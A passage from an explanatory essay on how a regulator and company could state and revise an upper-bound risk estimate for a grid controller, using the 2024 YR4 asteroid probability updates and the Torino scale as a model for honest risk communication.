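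That comparison resembles a drug facts box, which shows results for people who took the drug beside results for people who took a dummy pill. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* recommends placing benefits beside harms because patients have to weigh one against the other. But the chemical manual advises managers to explain benefits separately, since mentioning jobs or taxes can sound like bribery or blackmail. The advice probably differs because a patient gets both the benefit and the side effects, whereas a plant's neighbours may get only the emissions. Fewer deaths from blackouts would benefit the same residents who bear the controller's risk, so that figure belongs beside the bound, but the company's savings don't.

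### When the number changes

A bound can move without any change to the controller, and readers who don't expect this may think someone made a mistake. Astronomers had to explain such changes in early 2025, after they discovered asteroid 2024 YR4, which had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) put the chance at 1.2% in January. The later figures come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025).

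| Date in 2025 | NASA | ESA |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | – | 1.2% |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| 19 February | 1.5% | About half the peak |
| 20 February | 0.28% | – |
| Late February | 0.004% | 0.001% |

The estimated chance of a collision rose and then collapsed because new observations narrowed the range of the asteroid's possible positions. If those positions on that day form a line 100 Earths long, with Earth somewhere on it, and each is equally likely, the chance of a collision is 1%. If new observations shorten the line to 33 Earths and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%, although the asteroid has not changed course. If more observations shorten the line again and Earth falls outside it, the chance drops to zero.

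ESA told readers in January that the chance of impact often rises before it quickly falls to zero, and NASA also warned that it could go up or disappear. When it did both, the agencies could point to these warnings. Moonlight prevented new observations for about a week in February (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*), and NASA explained the gap in its update. While the chance of hitting Earth fell, NASA separately reported that the chance of hitting the Moon had risen from 0.8% to 1.7%. Later observations ruled out that collision as well (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026, *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*).

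Astronomers had learned from earlier alarms. Since 1999 they have used the Torino scale, which combines the probability and severity of an impact in one number from 0 to 10. Critics complained that the scale frightened people, according to MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*. NASA official Donald Yeomans said in Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised* that the public saw NASA predict an impact and withdraw the prediction the next day. Astronomers considered keeping possible collisions secret but decided to publish what they knew.

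The revision of the Torino scale for asteroid hazards changed the descriptions but not the calculations. The label for levels 2 to 4 changed from "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers". In NASA's published version of the current wording, level 3 means a chance of at least 1% of a collision that could cause local destruction. According to the description, new observations will most likely reduce the level to 0, and the public and officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than ten years away. When asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3, readers of the scale therefore learned what the number meant, who should care and what would probably happen next.

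The grid regulator can copy most of this, but it cannot say that the number will probably fall. An asteroid either hits or misses, so if the stated 3% chance of impact is sound, enough observations will bring it to zero 97 times out of 100 and to 100% the other 3 times. An upper probability has no such tendency, so the regulator can say only that the bound may rise or fall, and state on the certificate when the next review is due and what could change the result.

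The announcement of a revision should give both figures, the reason and anything that has stayed the same:

> The highest estimate of the chance that the controller causes a deadly blackout has risen from 3 to 5 in a million per grid per year, because an outside team found a fourth model that fits the evidence. The controller and the grid have not changed. The new figure is still below the limit of 10 in a million. Over the whole plan, the chance of at least one deadly blackout is now at most 5%, up from 3%.

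The company should take the same care when an estimate falls. If the engineers ruled out model C, the company might announce that it had "cut the risk by 87%", although only the estimate had changed. Hart and colleagues advise against such relative figures because they look more impressive than the absolute change. It would be more accurate to say, "The highest estimate fell from 3 to 0.4 in a million because new storm data ruled out one model."

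Old certificates also stay in circulation. ESA's January notice, which has drawn more than 190,000 views, now opens with a statement that the asteroid no longer poses a significant risk. A regulator could mark an outdated certificate the same way instead of deleting it. Neither space agency reported testing whether the public understood its updates, so their practice is a sensible but unproven model.

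### Will people quote the number without its conditions?

This careful drafting may be wasted, because newspapers could print only "3 in a million". Past cases support this concern. The press release for the 1975 reactor study left out an important qualification from the study's summary, and senior American environmental officials usually heard only the upper bound on a cancer risk.

Leaving out the number would not solve the problem, because people also shorten verbal descriptions. Axios, for example, dropped the "very" from Anthropic's "very low but not negligible". Someone who sees "3 in a million" on its own can at least look up what the number refers to in the certificate.

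Careful wording can limit the damage. The first sentence of the public version gives the harm, the grid and the period, and says that 3 in a million is the highest of three estimates. If a journalist quotes only that sentence, readers lose the warning that all three estimates could be wrong, but still see that the engineers have more than one estimate. The original wording, "at most 3 in a million per system-year", gives them much less information. EFSA's rule that headlines must match the certainty of the assessment would also prevent the regulator from announcing "Controller certified safe" above a carefully worded text.

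The regulator could go further and require the company, as a condition of approval, to state the harm, the unit, the period and the rating of the evidence whenever it quotes the bound. This requirement would cover the company's advertisements and press releases, where many shortened versions would probably first appear, but it would not bind newspapers or campaigners.

The warning that the models may be wrong is the part most likely to be lost, and no wording can fully prevent that. Including doubt about the models in the published probability would preserve it, but that probability would then be mostly a guess. A separate warning is better as long as the deciding official receives it in full. Without it, a resident may worry too little or too much, but the official could approve 1,000 controllers based on three models that nobody has compared with a working system.
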